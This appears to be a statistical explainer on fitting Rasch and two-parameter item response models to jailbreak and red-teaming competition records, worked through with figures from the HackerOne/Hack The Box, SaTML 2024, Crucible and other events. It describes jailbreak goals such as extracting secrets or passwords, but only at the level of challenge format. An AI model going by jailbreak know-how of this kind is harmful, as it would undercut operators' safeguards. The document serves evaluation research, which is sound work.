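# Item response theory for jailbreak challenge records: separating how hard a challenge is from how skilled the attacker is

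## What jailbreak challenge records contain and what the models assume

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that use a table of right and wrong answers to estimate, on one scale, how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), it began in psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, as an alternative to classical test theory.

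A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets an AI model to do what its developer or operator has forbidden, such as giving away a password. Red teaming means attacking a system to find such weaknesses. Companies and universities now run it as a competition, with points, leaderboards and sometimes prize money. They mostly report the results as solve rates, for example that 98% of players broke one defence and 34% broke another. But a solve rate depends on who attacked the defence and for how long, as well as on how strong it was. Item response theory offers a way to separate these factors. It is much less clear whether it works when players pick their own targets, trade tactics and improve quickly.

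*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a fairly typical event, which the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran for ten days in September 2025. It had 504 registrants and 11 challenges. Two challenges required players to make a model produce a wrong output, such as raising the priority of a support ticket, and the other nine required them to extract protected information. Rules vary between events. Gray Swan, which runs red-teaming arenas, gave its DEF CON 33 contest four tiers of rising difficulty, unlimited attempts and an automatic grader, and asked players not to use bots. In the contest at SaTML 2024, an academic conference on machine learning security, teams wrote defences to protect a secret and then attacked one another's. The organisers ranked attackers by their total points across defences (*Dataset and Lessons Learned from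 the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*, 2024).

Each record in the HackerOne event held a timestamp, a user and team identifier, and the challenge. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that Crucible, a standing platform run by the company Dreadnode, also stores the inputs, the outputs and whether the attack succeeded. Crucible accepts attacks through a web chat or from a program, so a "player" in its log may be a person typing or a person's script.

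### From log to solve matrix

A solve matrix has a row for each player and a column for each challenge. An analyst writes 1 in a cell if any of the player's attempts on that challenge succeeded and 0 if they all failed, and leaves the cell blank if the player never tried. Combining attempts this way changes the numbers a great deal.

The solve rate depends on how the chats are grouped, as the data card of *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* shows. The attack phase produced 137,063 chats against 44 defences, and 5,461 of them (4%) extracted the secret. Grouping the same chats by user and defence gives 1,800 filled cells, of which 747 (41.5%) are solves. Grouping them by team and defence gives 1,186 filled cells, of which 610 (51%) are solves. A team row credits every member with the best member's result, so the analyst has to decide whether to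 treat users or teams as the players before fitting a model.

This step discards the number of attempts, and so the record of how hard each attacker tried. *IH-Challenge* (2026), which introduces training data that teaches models which party's instructions take priority, reports a test with 127 paid red-teamers. Against GPT-5-Mini, they succeeded on 36.2% of tasks but only 1.5% of attempts. Against a version of the model with extra training, these rates fell to 11.7% and 0.4%. The average number of attempts per task rose from about 33 to 52. Because the red-teamers tried harder against the stronger target, the solve rates somewhat understate the difference in robustness between the two models.

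A solve is in effect the best result of many attempts, so repetition alone can produce one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then K attempts yield at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives an example in which a 1% chance per attempt becomes a 98% chance over 392 attempts. The chapter draws on *Comparison requires valid measurement*, in which Chouldechova and colleagues (2026) complain that red-teaming studies report attack success rates before settling what the rates are supposed to measure.

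Blanks need as much care as attempts, because counting them as failures changes the solve rate. In the HackerOne event, 217 teams solved at least one challenge. Of these, 74 solved the final challenge (scored 1), 96 opened it and failed (scored 0), and 47 never opened it (left blank). The solve rate is 34% if the blanks count as failures and 44% if they are left out. The zeros also don't distinguish levels of effort, since a team that opened a challenge and left after a minute gets the same 0 as a team that worked on it all weekend. Bozdemir and colleagues also define an active player as one with at least one solve, which excludes anyone who tried but solved nothing from the denominator.

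### Equal solve rates, unequal challenges

Comparing columns of the matrix directly can mislead. Suppose 100 novices try challenge A, 100 experts try challenge B, and 40 people in each group succeed. Both challenges have a solve rate of 40%. Most people would guess that B is harder because experts tried it, but the matrix doesn't record who is a novice and who is an expert.

Now let both groups try a further challenge, C. Of the novices 27 solve it, and of the experts 73. A few rows of the matrix might look like this, with a dash for a blank:

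| Player | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice 1 | 1 | – | 0 |
| Novice 2 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Expert 1 | – | 0 | 1 |
| Expert 2 | – | 1 | 1 |

Column C shows how far apart the two groups are in skill, and that difference makes it possible to compare A and B. Without a shared challenge, or a longer chain of shared challenges and players, the matrix would split into two parts that no model could compare.

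*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) simulates the same problem with security products in place of players. A weak product faces only the three easiest of six attacks and a strong product faces the four hardest, so they have only one attack in common. Plain averages are misleading, but item response theory recovers the correct order. The simulation sets the true difficulties and discriminations in advance, so it shows that the method works when the model is right, which is not guaranteed for competition records.

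### The Rasch and two-parameter models

The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, gives the chance that a player solves a challenge as

P(solve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the player's skill and b is the challenge's difficulty. Only the gap between them matters. When θ equals b the chance is one half. The unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and under the Rasch model the logit of a solve is simply θ − b. Each extra logit of skill multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

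The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, for each challenge:

P(solve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The larger a is, the more steeply the chance of a solve climbs as skill passes the challenge's difficulty. When a is 1 for every challenge, the formula reduces to the Rasch model.

| Skill gap, θ − b (logits) | a = 0.5 | a = 1 (Rasch) | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 27% | 12% | 2% |
| −1 | 38% | 27% | 12% |
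| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |

We can now finish the invented example if we assume that everyone within a group has the same skill. On challenge C, the novices' odds are 27 to 73 and the experts' are 73 to 27, which puts the groups two logits apart. Each group solved its own challenge at odds of 40 to 60, so B must be two logits harder than A. The Rasch model then predicts that experts would solve A 83% of the time and novices would solve B 8% of the time. If all 200 players had tried both challenges, the solve rates would have been about 62% for A and 24% for B. Real players don't fall into just two skill levels, so we have to estimate every θ and b together from the whole matrix.

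Predictions depend only on the gap between skill and difficulty, so adding 5 to every skill and every difficulty changes none of them, and analysts fix the scale's zero by convention. *CWE-bench* (2026), which set 250 security tasks for AI agents, centres the agents' abilities at zero. *MathDuels* (2026), in which language models write mathematics problems for one another, fixes the rating of one reference model. *MathDuels* also notes that the Rasch model is mathematically identical to the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from wins and losses, if each attempt is treated as a match between a solver and a problem.

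Under the Rasch model, a challenge that is harder for one player is harder for all of them, but under the two-parameter model the order can depend on the player's skill. For example, a weak player at θ = −2 has a 2% chance of solving a steep challenge with a = 2 and b = 0, and a 22% chance of solving a shallow one with a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. For a strong player at θ = 2, the chances are 98% and 68%. Challenges are likely to be shallow where luck plays a large part, as it may in jailbreaking. Bozdemir and colleagues warn that target models and guardrails can behave differently from one run to the next, so that even the intended solution sometimes fails.

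### What the models take for granted

Both models calculate the probability of a whole solve matrix by multiplying the probabilities of the 1s and 0s in its filled cells. This is valid only under local independence, which means that once skill and difficulty are known, the result in one cell does not help predict the result in any other.

For a single player, the model assumes that results on different challenges are independent, given the player's skill and the challenges' difficulty. If a player's skill equals the difficulty of two challenges, the player has a 50% chance of solving each and, under independence, a 25% chance of solving both. But if one template solves both, the true chance of solving both is close to 50%, and the model counts one discovery as two separate pieces of evidence of skill. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) reports that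 crowdworkers did something similar, writing many near-identical attacks by changing a word or two in a fixed pattern.

The assumption also has to hold between players. This is rarely a concern in exams, where candidates sit apart and are supervised, but players in a jailbreak competition may have a chat server. If one player posts a working approach and twenty others use it within the hour, the model treats the results as twenty-one independent successes and gives the challenge a low difficulty estimate.

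Unidimensionality is the assumption that a single skill accounts for all the systematic differences between players. Two players with the same θ must then have the same chance of success on any given challenge. But one player might be good at persuading a language model and poor at disguising requests in code, while another has the opposite strengths. Both might end up with a middling θ, and the item response model would be wrong about both of them on nearly every challenge. Multidimensional models allow each player several skills, so the curve relating skill to success becomes a surface, but they need more data.

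The formulas also give each player one θ and each challenge one b for the whole event, so they don't account for players improving with practice or an operator patching the target model halfway through.

### Language models as test-takers, attackers as test-takers

Most work that applies item response theory to AI safety treats the language model, rather than the attacker, as the test-taker and the prompts as the questions. In Stanford AIMS Lab's formulation, a model answers "correctly" by resisting an attack, θ is the model's robustness, and b is the attack's strength.

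Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied item response theory to six safety benchmarks, each with 29 to 82 language models and 100 to 11,435 prompts. A cell of their matrix is 1 if the model responded safely. They chose the two-parameter model because prompts varied widely in how sharply they separated safer models from less safe ones. The fitted abilities ranked the models almost exactly as the raw safety scores did, with rank correlations of 0.97 or more on every benchmark. They also spread out models with similar raw scores. On one benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, but their fitted abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. That spread is based on few observations, since scores of 0.957 and 0.999 on a benchmark of 1,000 prompts differ by 42 answers.

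When attackers are the test-takers, θ is the skill of a person or team and b is the strength of a defended system. A failed attack is scored as 0, whereas the benchmark work scores it as a right answer. Mathematically, the change only transposes the table and flips a sign, but it matters a good deal in practice. Every model receives the same fixed benchmark prompts, while a player decides what to attack and when to give up, and learns from the last attempt and from other players.

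The table also has a different shape, since benchmarks have few test-takers and many questions, whereas the HackerOne event had hundreds of players and 11 challenges. A player's total can take only 12 values, so even a perfectly specified model would separate individual players coarsely. The difficulty estimates are more reliable because each is based on a couple of hundred players.

Blanks, where a player never attempted a challenge, make an even larger difference. When every test-taker attempts every question, the Rasch model ranks test-takers exactly as their total scores do. In *CWE-bench* each agent attempted each task four times, so the fitted abilities followed the success rates. The model also placed agents and tasks on a common scale, where 66 of the 250 tasks lay above the strongest agent (48 to 78 when the analysis resampled the data). When a competition matrix is full of blanks,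 the model can rank players and challenges differently from their raw totals. That is the reason to use it, but the new ranking is only as reliable as the model's assumptions.

*Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) is a precedent with human experts. It fitted a Rasch model to forensic examiners' decisions to separate each examiner's proficiency from the difficulty of the comparisons they had seen. It counted inconclusive decisions as neither right nor wrong, much like blanks in a solve matrix. The examiners were not competing with each other for a prize, as attackers in a jailbreak challenge may be.

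### Fits to human attackers, and the data that would allow one

In an early Anthropic study, Ganguli and colleagues had 324 crowdworkers attack language models of three sizes and four types, assigning workers to models at random. Some workers were far more effective than others. To check that this had not distorted the comparison of models, the researchers fitted a regression with a separate term for each worker, and the main results held. Like item response theory, the regression separated the effect of the person from the effect of the target. But it was linear, and its outcome was a score (the worker's own rating from 0 to 4, or an automatic harmlessness score) rather than whether the worker solved a challenge.

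The closest thing to a Rasch fit on human jailbreakers is a leaderboard. LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024) introduced a game in which players try to make a language model say a forbidden phrase. Its rating method, "Extended Elo", gives a strength to each player, each model and each phrase, and sets the player's chance of winning at

e^player / (e^player + e^(model + phrase))

Dividing top and bottom by e^player turns this into the Rasch formula, where θ is the player's strength and b is the sum of the model's and the phrase's strengths. Splitting b this way reduces the data needed, because the method estimates one number per model and one per phrase instead of one per pairing. It also assumes that a phrase adds the same difficulty on every model, which seems doubtful if developers train against different lists of words.

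The game's one real advantage as a measuring instrument is that the platform draws the model and the phrase, so players cannot choose easy targets. But the analysis is thin. The announcement gives no margins of error and no check that the statistical model fits. It codes the outcome as 1 if the player "won (or forfeited)", which, read literally, rewards giving up, though this may be a slip in the write-up. The ratings update after every round, and Arena states in its note on the method that scores computed this way never converge, which suits a live leaderboard better than a study of difficulty.

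Beyond this, as of December 2026 there appears to be no published Rasch or two-parameter fit to the human players of HackAPrompt, Gandalf, Tensor Trust or SaTML 2024. It is less clear whether one exists for LLMail-Inject, a contest built around attacks hidden in e-mails. The gap is odd because such analyses are routine in educational testing. It may be partly due to the data organisers release. Fitting either model requires knowing which attempts came from the same player. Without player identifiers, only the solve rate for each challenge remains, and that mixes the challenge's difficulty with the players' skill.

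| Record | Player identifier | Outcome | Main obstacle to a fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic red-team data, 2022 | Anonymous number, public | Player's own rating, 0 to 4 | No agreed pass mark |
| SaTML 2024 | Anonymous user code, public | Secret extracted or not | Users and teams give different matrices |
| Gandalf trial, subsample | User code, public | Success column empty | Solves need reconstructing |
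| HackerOne event, 2025 | In the organisers' logs | Challenge solved or not | Only totals published |
| RedTeam Arena | In the platform's records | Round won or lost | Release planned in 2024, not confirmed |

In Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera, players try to get a model to reveal a password at each level. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) released 279,000 attacks from the game in *Gandalf the Red*. The subsample that Lakera hosts lists the user, the level, the defence and the order of the levels. Its success column is empty, so an analyst would have to infer solves from other columns, perhaps from whether the player reached the next level. HackAPrompt, described in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023), drew over 2,800 participants and more than 600,000 prompts. It would be a richer source if its public rows link each prompt to a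 player.

The Anthropic data would need a cut-off to turn ratings into solves. When Ganguli and colleagues counted a rating of 3 or more as a success, the attackers and three independent reviewers agreed only moderately (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement). About 50 of the workers also produced some 80% of the attacks, which leaves little information about the other workers. SaTML 2024 is the better candidate because it has a clear outcome, whether the player extracted a secret. Its public sample record also includes a user code, and its 1,800 filled cells divide fairly evenly between solves and failures.

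## How skill and difficulty are estimated from a solve matrix

To fit a Rasch model, an analyst looks for the skills and difficulties that make the observed solve matrix most probable. Write x = 1 for a solve and x = 0 for a failure. The probability of the result in one filled cell is then

exp(x(θ − b)) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

which equals the chance of a solve when x is 1 and the chance of a failure when x is 0. The product of these probabilities over all the filled cells is the likelihood, and its logarithm is easier to work with:

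log L = Σ rᵢθᵢ − Σ sⱼbⱼ − Σ log(1 + exp(θᵢ − bⱼ))

Here rᵢ is the number of challenges that player i solved, sⱼ is the number of players who solved challenge j, and the last sum runs over the filled cells. The formula depends only on these row and column totals and the record of who tried what, not on the individual 1s and 0s.

At the maximum, the model's predicted number of solves for each player and solvers for each challenge equals the actual number. Software starts from a guess and adjusts the θs and bs until both conditions hold.

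### Why a player's total is enough

A statistic is sufficient for a parameter if it contains all the information in the data about that parameter. In the Rasch model, a player's total is sufficient for θ, provided we know which challenges the player tried. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment* explains that an analyst can therefore ignore which items a person got right. It adds that, conversely, the psychometrician Gerhard Fischer derived the Rasch formula by assuming a sufficient total, a single skill, local independence and smooth curves that rise with skill.

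If two players each try all eleven challenges, and one solves only the easiest while the other solves only the hardest, the Rasch model gives them the same skill estimate. The second record is much less probable than the first, but by the same factor at every value of θ, so it is not evidence for a higher θ. It is evidence that the model fits the second player badly, perhaps because someone gave them the solution.

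The two-parameter model treats these players differently because its sufficient statistic for skill is a total of solves weighted by each challenge's discrimination. The analyst has to estimate those weights from the same matrix.

### Cancelling skill with two challenges

Because the total captures skill, an analyst can compare two challenges without knowing how skilled anyone is. Take a player of skill θ who tries challenges A and B. The chance of solving only A, divided by the chance of solving only B, is

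[P(A)(1 − P(B))] / [(1 − P(A))P(B)] = exp(θ − b_A) / exp(θ − b_B) = exp(b_B − b_A)

Because the skill term θ cancels, a novice and an expert who each solve exactly one of the two challenges are equally likely to have solved A, although the expert is more likely to solve both and the novice is more likely to solve neither.

Suppose 150 players try both challenges, with these results:

| | Solved B | Failed B |
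|---|---|---|
| Solved A | 60 | 40 |
| Failed A | 10 | 40 |

Among the 50 players who solved exactly one of the two challenges, 40 solved A and 10 solved B. The ratio is 4, so B is harder by log 4, or 1.39 logits. The standard error, the typical size of the error in an estimate, is √(1/40 + 1/10) = 0.35, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.1 logits.

The other 100 players contribute nothing to this estimate. The raw solve rates, 67% for A and 47% for B, include them and are only 0.83 logits apart. Averaging over players of very different skill brings the log-odds of the solve rates closer together, so solve rates understate differences in difficulty even when every player attempts every challenge.

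The same cancellation works with more challenges. The analyst takes each player's total number of solves as given and models which challenges they solved. If a player solved all but one, the probability that they missed a given challenge is proportional to exp(b), where b is that challenge's difficulty, regardless of the player's skill. For example, if three challenges have difficulties 0, 1 and 2, the probability that a player who solved two of them missed the easiest is 9%, compared with 24% for the middle one and 67% for the hardest.

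In *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model*, Yang and Ma (2024) turn the two-challenge argument into a method for matrices with many blanks. For each player, they split the challenges the player tried into random pairs, with no challenge in more than one pair. They keep the pairs in which the player solved one and failed the other, and treat each as a match between two challenges. Using each result only once keeps the matches independent but loses some information, which they recover by repeating the random split and averaging the estimates. The method can't use results from a player who tried only one challenge to estimate difficulty. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (2026) applies a different ranking algorithm to the same pairs. Both papers prove their error bounds for blanks that fall at random,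 which is a strong assumption when players choose their own challenges.

### Joint, conditional and marginal likelihood

Joint maximum likelihood estimates every θ and every b together by maximising the formula at the start of this section. It is simple and fast, but it exaggerates differences in difficulty when there are few challenges. In the two-challenge example, the 50 players who solved exactly one challenge get an estimated skill halfway between b_A and b_B. Because 40 of them solved A, half the estimated gap between b_A and b_B must equal log 4. The full gap is therefore estimated at 2.77 logits, exactly twice the conditional estimate.

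More players would not reduce the exaggeration, because each one adds another θ to estimate. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) gives this as the reason joint estimation is inconsistent, meaning that its estimates need not approach the true values as data accumulate. Adding challenges does reduce the exaggeration. A standard correction for J challenges multiplies the estimates by (J − 1)/J, which implies an excess of about 10% with eleven challenges. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in their review *Item Response Theory*, note that the estimates become consistent if the numbers of people and items both grow at suitable rates. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) proves a related result for large matrices in which each person answers few items. Both results depend on the number of items being large, so they offer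 little assurance for a competition with eleven challenges.

Conditional maximum likelihood generalises the cancellation above. It chooses the difficulties that maximise the probability of the players' solve patterns given their total numbers of solves. Skill drops out of this probability, so the method needs no assumption about how skill is distributed. But it works only if the unweighted total is a sufficient statistic for skill, which restricts it to the Rasch model and its close relatives.

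Marginal maximum likelihood assumes that players' skills come from some distribution, usually a normal one. It averages the probability of each player's row over that distribution and chooses the difficulties that make the averaged probabilities largest. Chen and colleagues call it the most commonly used method. It can fit the two-parameter model, and it automatically puts players who tried different but overlapping sets of challenges on one scale. Its weakness is that the assumed distribution may be wrong. For example, if a competition attracts both professional red-teamers and beginners, the skill distribution may have two peaks, unlike a normal distribution.

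| Method | How it handles skill | Players who solved all or none | Fits the two-parameter model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Estimates one θ per player | No finite θ, so the analyst removes them | Yes, with the same bias problem |
| Conditional | Cancels it by fixing totals | No information about difficulty | No |
| Marginal | Assumes a distribution | Keeps them | Yes |

For a small competition, conditional estimation seems the safest way to get Rasch difficulties, with a marginal fit as a check. If the two sets of estimates differ substantially, the first thing to suspect is the skill distribution assumed in the marginal fit.

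### The zero point, connected records and infinite estimates

The scale has no natural zero, so eleven challenges give only ten independent differences in difficulty, and the analyst has to choose the zero point. The analyst can set the average difficulty to zero, which is convenient within one event, or set the average skill to zero, which makes each difficulty relative to whoever entered. The two-parameter model does not fix the unit either, because doubling every skill and difficulty while halving every discrimination changes no prediction. Analysts usually fix the unit by setting the standard deviation of skill to 1.

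An analyst also has to confirm that shared challenges and players link the whole matrix. *Inverse Suitability* (Carucci, 2026) describes a model that separates kitesurfers' skill from the difficulty of wind conditions, and its check for these links would also suit competitions. Before fitting the model, the software links each rider to every condition that rider has faced. If the links do not join all the riders into one network, the software does not estimate skill and difficulty separately. Carucci tested the model only on simulated riders, but the requirement is mathematical and applies to any such data.

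The joint and conditional methods require more than a network of attempts. An analyst can represent the results by drawing an arrow from challenge A to challenge B whenever some player solved A and failed B. Finite estimates of all the difficulties exist only if the arrows lead from every challenge to every other, directly or through other challenges. If 40 players solved A and failed B and nobody did the reverse, the ratio is 40 to 0 and the estimated gap in difficulty is infinite, because the records show that B is harder but put no upper limit on how much harder.

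A player who solves every challenge has no finite maximum-likelihood skill estimate. If eleven challenges all have difficulty 0, a player with skill θ = 3 would solve all of them 59% of the time, a player with θ = 5 would 93% of the time, and a player with θ = 7 would 99% of the time. The likelihood of a perfect record keeps rising with θ, so no finite θ maximizes it. Similarly, the skill estimate for a player who failed every challenge is minus infinity, as is the difficulty estimate for a challenge that everyone solved.

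These cases need information from outside the player's own results. In a marginal fit, it comes from the assumed skill distribution, which pulls the skill estimate for a perfect record towards the average. Carucci relies on the same kind of shrinkage for riders who always succeed. The resulting estimate is finite, but how far it lies above the other players' estimates depends partly on the distribution the analyst chose.

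### How precise the estimates can be

The log-likelihood also determines precision. As θ changes, its slope is the player's actual number of solves minus the expected number. The rate at which that slope falls is the information about θ:

information = Σ P(1 − P)

summed over the challenges the player tried. The standard error of θ is approximately 1/√information. The product P(1 − P) is largest at P = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, so a challenge tells most about players who have an even chance of solving it.

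Eleven challenges give at most 11 × 0.25 = 2.75 units of information, so the standard error of a player's estimated skill is at least 1/√2.75 = 0.60 logits, and a 95% interval is at least 2.4 logits wide. If two players try the same eleven equally hard challenges and one solves six while the other solves eight, their estimated skills differ by 0.80 logits, with a standard error of 0.91. A leaderboard would rank them several places apart even though the difference is smaller than its standard error. Halving the best-case standard error to 0.30 would take 45 challenges.

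Most players' skill is estimated less precisely than in the best case, because most challenges are too easy or too hard for them. If a strong player has an even chance on one challenge and a 95% chance on each of ten others, the results give only 0.73 units of information about their skill, so the standard error is about 1.2 logits.

The same formula gives the information about a challenge's difficulty when the sum runs over the players in that challenge's column of the matrix. With 217 players, this information could reach 54, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.14 logits.

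In the two-parameter model each term becomes a²P(1 − P), so a challenge with a = 2 gives at most one unit of information, four times the maximum for a challenge with a = 1. This gain is real only if the analyst has an accurate estimate of the discrimination, a.

### What a Rasch fit adds to a complete matrix

Because of sufficiency, Rasch skills follow the order of raw totals when every player tries every challenge, as the eleven AI agents did in *CWE-bench*. The fit also predicts the chance that a particular agent will solve a particular task. On the task of median difficulty, that chance is 77% for the top tier of agents, 61% for the middle tier and 42% for the lower tier. *CWE-bench* also refitted the model 300 times to resampled data to estimate margins of error. The intervals of the top four agents overlapped, so their order is uncertain.

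The logit scale also corrects for how scores bunch together near the ends of the range. With eleven equally hard challenges, going from five solves to six raises estimated skill by 0.36 logits, while going from nine to ten raises it by 0.80, although each step adds one solve to the raw total. This correction depends on the shape of the Rasch curve, so it is reliable only to the extent that the Rasch model fits the data.

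*CWE-bench* can estimate an agent's ability more precisely than a task's difficulty, which is roughly the reverse of a competition. Each agent made 1,000 attempts, which would allow a standard error as low as 0.06 logits for its ability. Each task received only 44 attempts, so the standard error for its difficulty is at least 0.30 logits. Some tasks were never solved, so maximum likelihood alone gives them no finite difficulty, and their positions on the benchmark's difficulty plot must depend on some further constraint.

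### The Hack The Box competition

The HackerOne and Hack The Box contest shows how much can be learned from published figures. *LLMs adversarial testing with HackerOne*, the organisers' announcement by Bozdemir and Bertollo, limited teams to one person, so each "team" in the results is an individual. The rules prohibited brute-force attacks. The format was "jeopardy-style", which normally means separate challenges that players can take in any order. The contest ended with a more elaborate "boss" scenario.

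Bozdemir and colleagues report how many teams solved each challenge. The last column below follows from their other figures, as explained after the table.

| Challenge | Teams that solved it | Share of 217 active teams | Solves by the 94 teams that missed at least one of the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-Cars AI | 213 | 98% | 90 |
| Leaks Premium | 182 | 84% | 59 |
| Grandmonty AI | 182 | 84% | 59 |
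| Allsafe Tickets | 182 | 84% | 59 |
| Cosmic Crisis | 175 | 81% | 52 |
| Cruiselist AI | 169 | 78% | 46 |
| Stock Signals | 168 | 77% | 45 |
| Auction Chat | 153 | 71% | 30 |
| Pump Signals AI | 139 | 64% | 16 |
| Gate Chat | 133 | 61% | 10 |
| Performance Crossroads (final) | 74 | 34% | 2 |

The solves add up to 1,770, but the paper's text gives 1,772, and its percentages imply 216 active teams instead of 217. Neither discrepancy affects what follows.

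Seventy-two teams, a third of the active field, solved all eleven challenges. These teams have no finite maximum-likelihood estimate of skill, and they cannot be ranked against one another by what they solved.

The paper also splits the active teams at ten solves. Of the 124 teams with ten or more, 73 solved the final. Seventy-two of those had perfect records, and the other team missed one of the first ten challenges. The remaining 51 teams did not solve the final, so they must have solved all of the first ten. In total, 123 teams solved the first ten challenges, and 72 of them (59%) also solved the final. Of the 94 active teams that did not solve all of the first ten, only 2 (2%) solved the final.

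The two groups' log-odds of solving the final differ by 4.2, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.7 to 5.6, which is wide because one of the counts is only 2. A two-parameter model would give the final a high discrimination, because it estimates skill largely from the other ten challenges, and the chance of solving the final rises from almost nothing to better than even between the lower and upper parts of that scale. If skill is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the first ten challenges sorted the teams perfectly, the two groups' average skills would be 1.6 apart, which gives a crude discrimination estimate of about 2.6.

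A Rasch model can describe the same split with a wide spread of skill instead of a special slope for the final. Of the 52 teams that solved exactly ten challenges, 51 missed the final and one missed another challenge. By the rule for players who miss one challenge, exp(b) for the final is about 51 times the sum of exp(b) over the other ten. That makes the final at least 3.9 logits harder than any of them, even though its solve rate is only 1.1 logits below Gate Chat's. Both gaps can hold only if skill varies enormously, with many teams almost certain to solve the other ten and many others almost certain to fail the final.

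This estimate depends heavily on a few teams' results. If three teams, rather than one, had missed something else, the gap would fall from 3.9 to 2.8 logits. Only two teams solved the final but missed another challenge, so only they could provide an arrow from the final back to the other challenges. If those two teams never tried the challenges they missed, those cells are blank instead of 0, and the Rasch estimate of the final's difficulty is infinite.

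The steepness does not seem unique to the final. Gate Chat had 133 solvers, and 123 of them had also solved all of the other nine regular challenges. The natural explanation is that attack skill separated strong teams from weak ones across the whole competition. The final may be a particularly good test of that skill, since Bozdemir and colleagues describe it as a multi-step exploit that had to get around role-based access controls.

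Effort would produce a similar pattern. A player who spends forty hours on the event is more likely to solve both the first ten challenges and the final one than an equally skilled player who spends four. Excluding the 47 of 94 lower-scoring teams that never launched the final challenge narrows the gap to 3.5 logits. Shared solutions could also make success on different challenges correlate. The skill distribution may not be normal either. Bozdemir and colleagues call it bimodal, and a marginal fit that assumes a single peak may produce slopes that are too steep.

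A full fit could help to choose among these explanations, but the published totals do not permit one. Row and column totals would be enough to fit the Rasch model if the matrix were complete. However, it has 2,387 cells (217 teams by eleven challenges), and the platform logged only 2,116 launches of challenge environments, so at least 271 cells are blank. The paper separates failures from blanks only for the final. A two-parameter fit also requires knowing which challenges each team solved, not just how many. The organisers could release this information from their logs as an anonymised solve matrix with 217 rows.

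### How many players a discrimination estimate needs

Even with the full matrix, 217 players and eleven challenges would be little data for estimating discrimination. *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* repeats the usual recommendation of 500 people for a two-parameter model. The number needed depends on test length and on how much error the analyst will accept, so simulations of smaller samples are more informative than a fixed rule.

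*Estimability before accuracy* (Özdemir, 2026) simulated classroom tests with 20 questions and 40 to 200 students. True discriminations lay between 1 and 2. With 40 students and no missing answers, the two-parameter fit failed more than half the time. With 100 students it nearly always ran, but the typical error in a discrimination was 0.61, and with 200 students it was still 0.36. The errors also inflated the largest estimated discrimination, which averaged 2.64 with 200 students, although no true value exceeded 2. When 15% of the answers were missing, the typical error with 200 students rose to 0.42.

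With 200 students, the typical error in the discrimination estimates was 0.36. If true discriminations are spread evenly between 1 and 2, assigning 1.5 to every question would give a typical error of only 0.29, so a single well-chosen value would have been more accurate than the separate estimates. The Rasch model also uses one discrimination value for all questions, which is a good reason to prefer it for a competition of this size even if the challenges do differ in discrimination. Difficulty is easier to estimate, and its typical error with 200 students was 0.22.

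Estimates from the Hack The Box data would probably be less accurate than those in Özdemir's simulation with the same number of people. There are about half as many challenges, so skill is measured less precisely. Most of the challenges are also easy for most teams. For example, only four active teams failed to solve Re-Cars AI, so its estimated discrimination would depend almost entirely on how those four did on the other challenges.

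*CurveShift* (2026) had a related problem when it added a term to a two-parameter model to test whether newer AI agents had improved on hard tasks by more than their general ability would predict. Newer agents also tended to have higher ability, so a steep slope for hard tasks and a separate advantage for newer agents explained nearly the same data. The estimated advantage changed sign depending on the model's setup and the starting values for the fit, and the slope was also unstable. An attempt to separate discrimination from effort in a jailbreak competition could easily fail in the same way, since the players who try hardest may also be the most skilled.

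*Sample-Size Planning in Item-Response Theory*, a tutorial, recommends simulating the planned design instead of relying on a fixed minimum sample size. Before an event, competition organisers could invent plausible skills, difficulties and discriminations, generate a solve matrix with about as many blanks as they expect, and fit the model. Repeating this a few hundred times would show how much the estimates differ from the invented values. For an event like this one, the simulation should include a large group of players who solve everything, because only the other players' results show how the challenges differ.

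## Which challenges players try, and how many times

Most people who use Crucible, Dreadnode's standing platform, try only a few of its challenges. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* analyses 400 days of its log, from February 2024 to March 2025, in which 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges. The mean user tried 3.96 challenges, the median user tried two, and 41.1% of users solved nothing. Ten of the challenges show the range:

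| Challenge | Users who tried it | Share of all users | Users who solved it | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| extractor | 831 | 49.6% | 277 | 33.3% |
| fragile | 449 | 26.8% | 48 | 10.7% |
| whatistheflag | 394 | 23.5% | 287 | 72.8% |
| puppeteer2 | 358 | 21.4% | 340 | 95.0% |
| puppeteer3 | 336 | 20.1% | 182 | 54.2% |
| brig1 | 311 | 18.6% | 14 | 4.5% |
| puppeteer4 | 242 | 14.5% | 150 | 62.0% |
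| pieceofcake | 92 | 5.5% | 87 | 94.6% |
| turtle | 87 | 5.2% | 10 | 11.5% |
| popcorn | 26 | 1.6% | 11 | 42.3% |

The 1,674 users filled 6,627 cells across the 30 challenges, about 13% of the 50,220 cells in a complete matrix. Of the filled cells, 3,233 are solves. In the Hack The Box competition, the share of cells filled could be as high as 89%.

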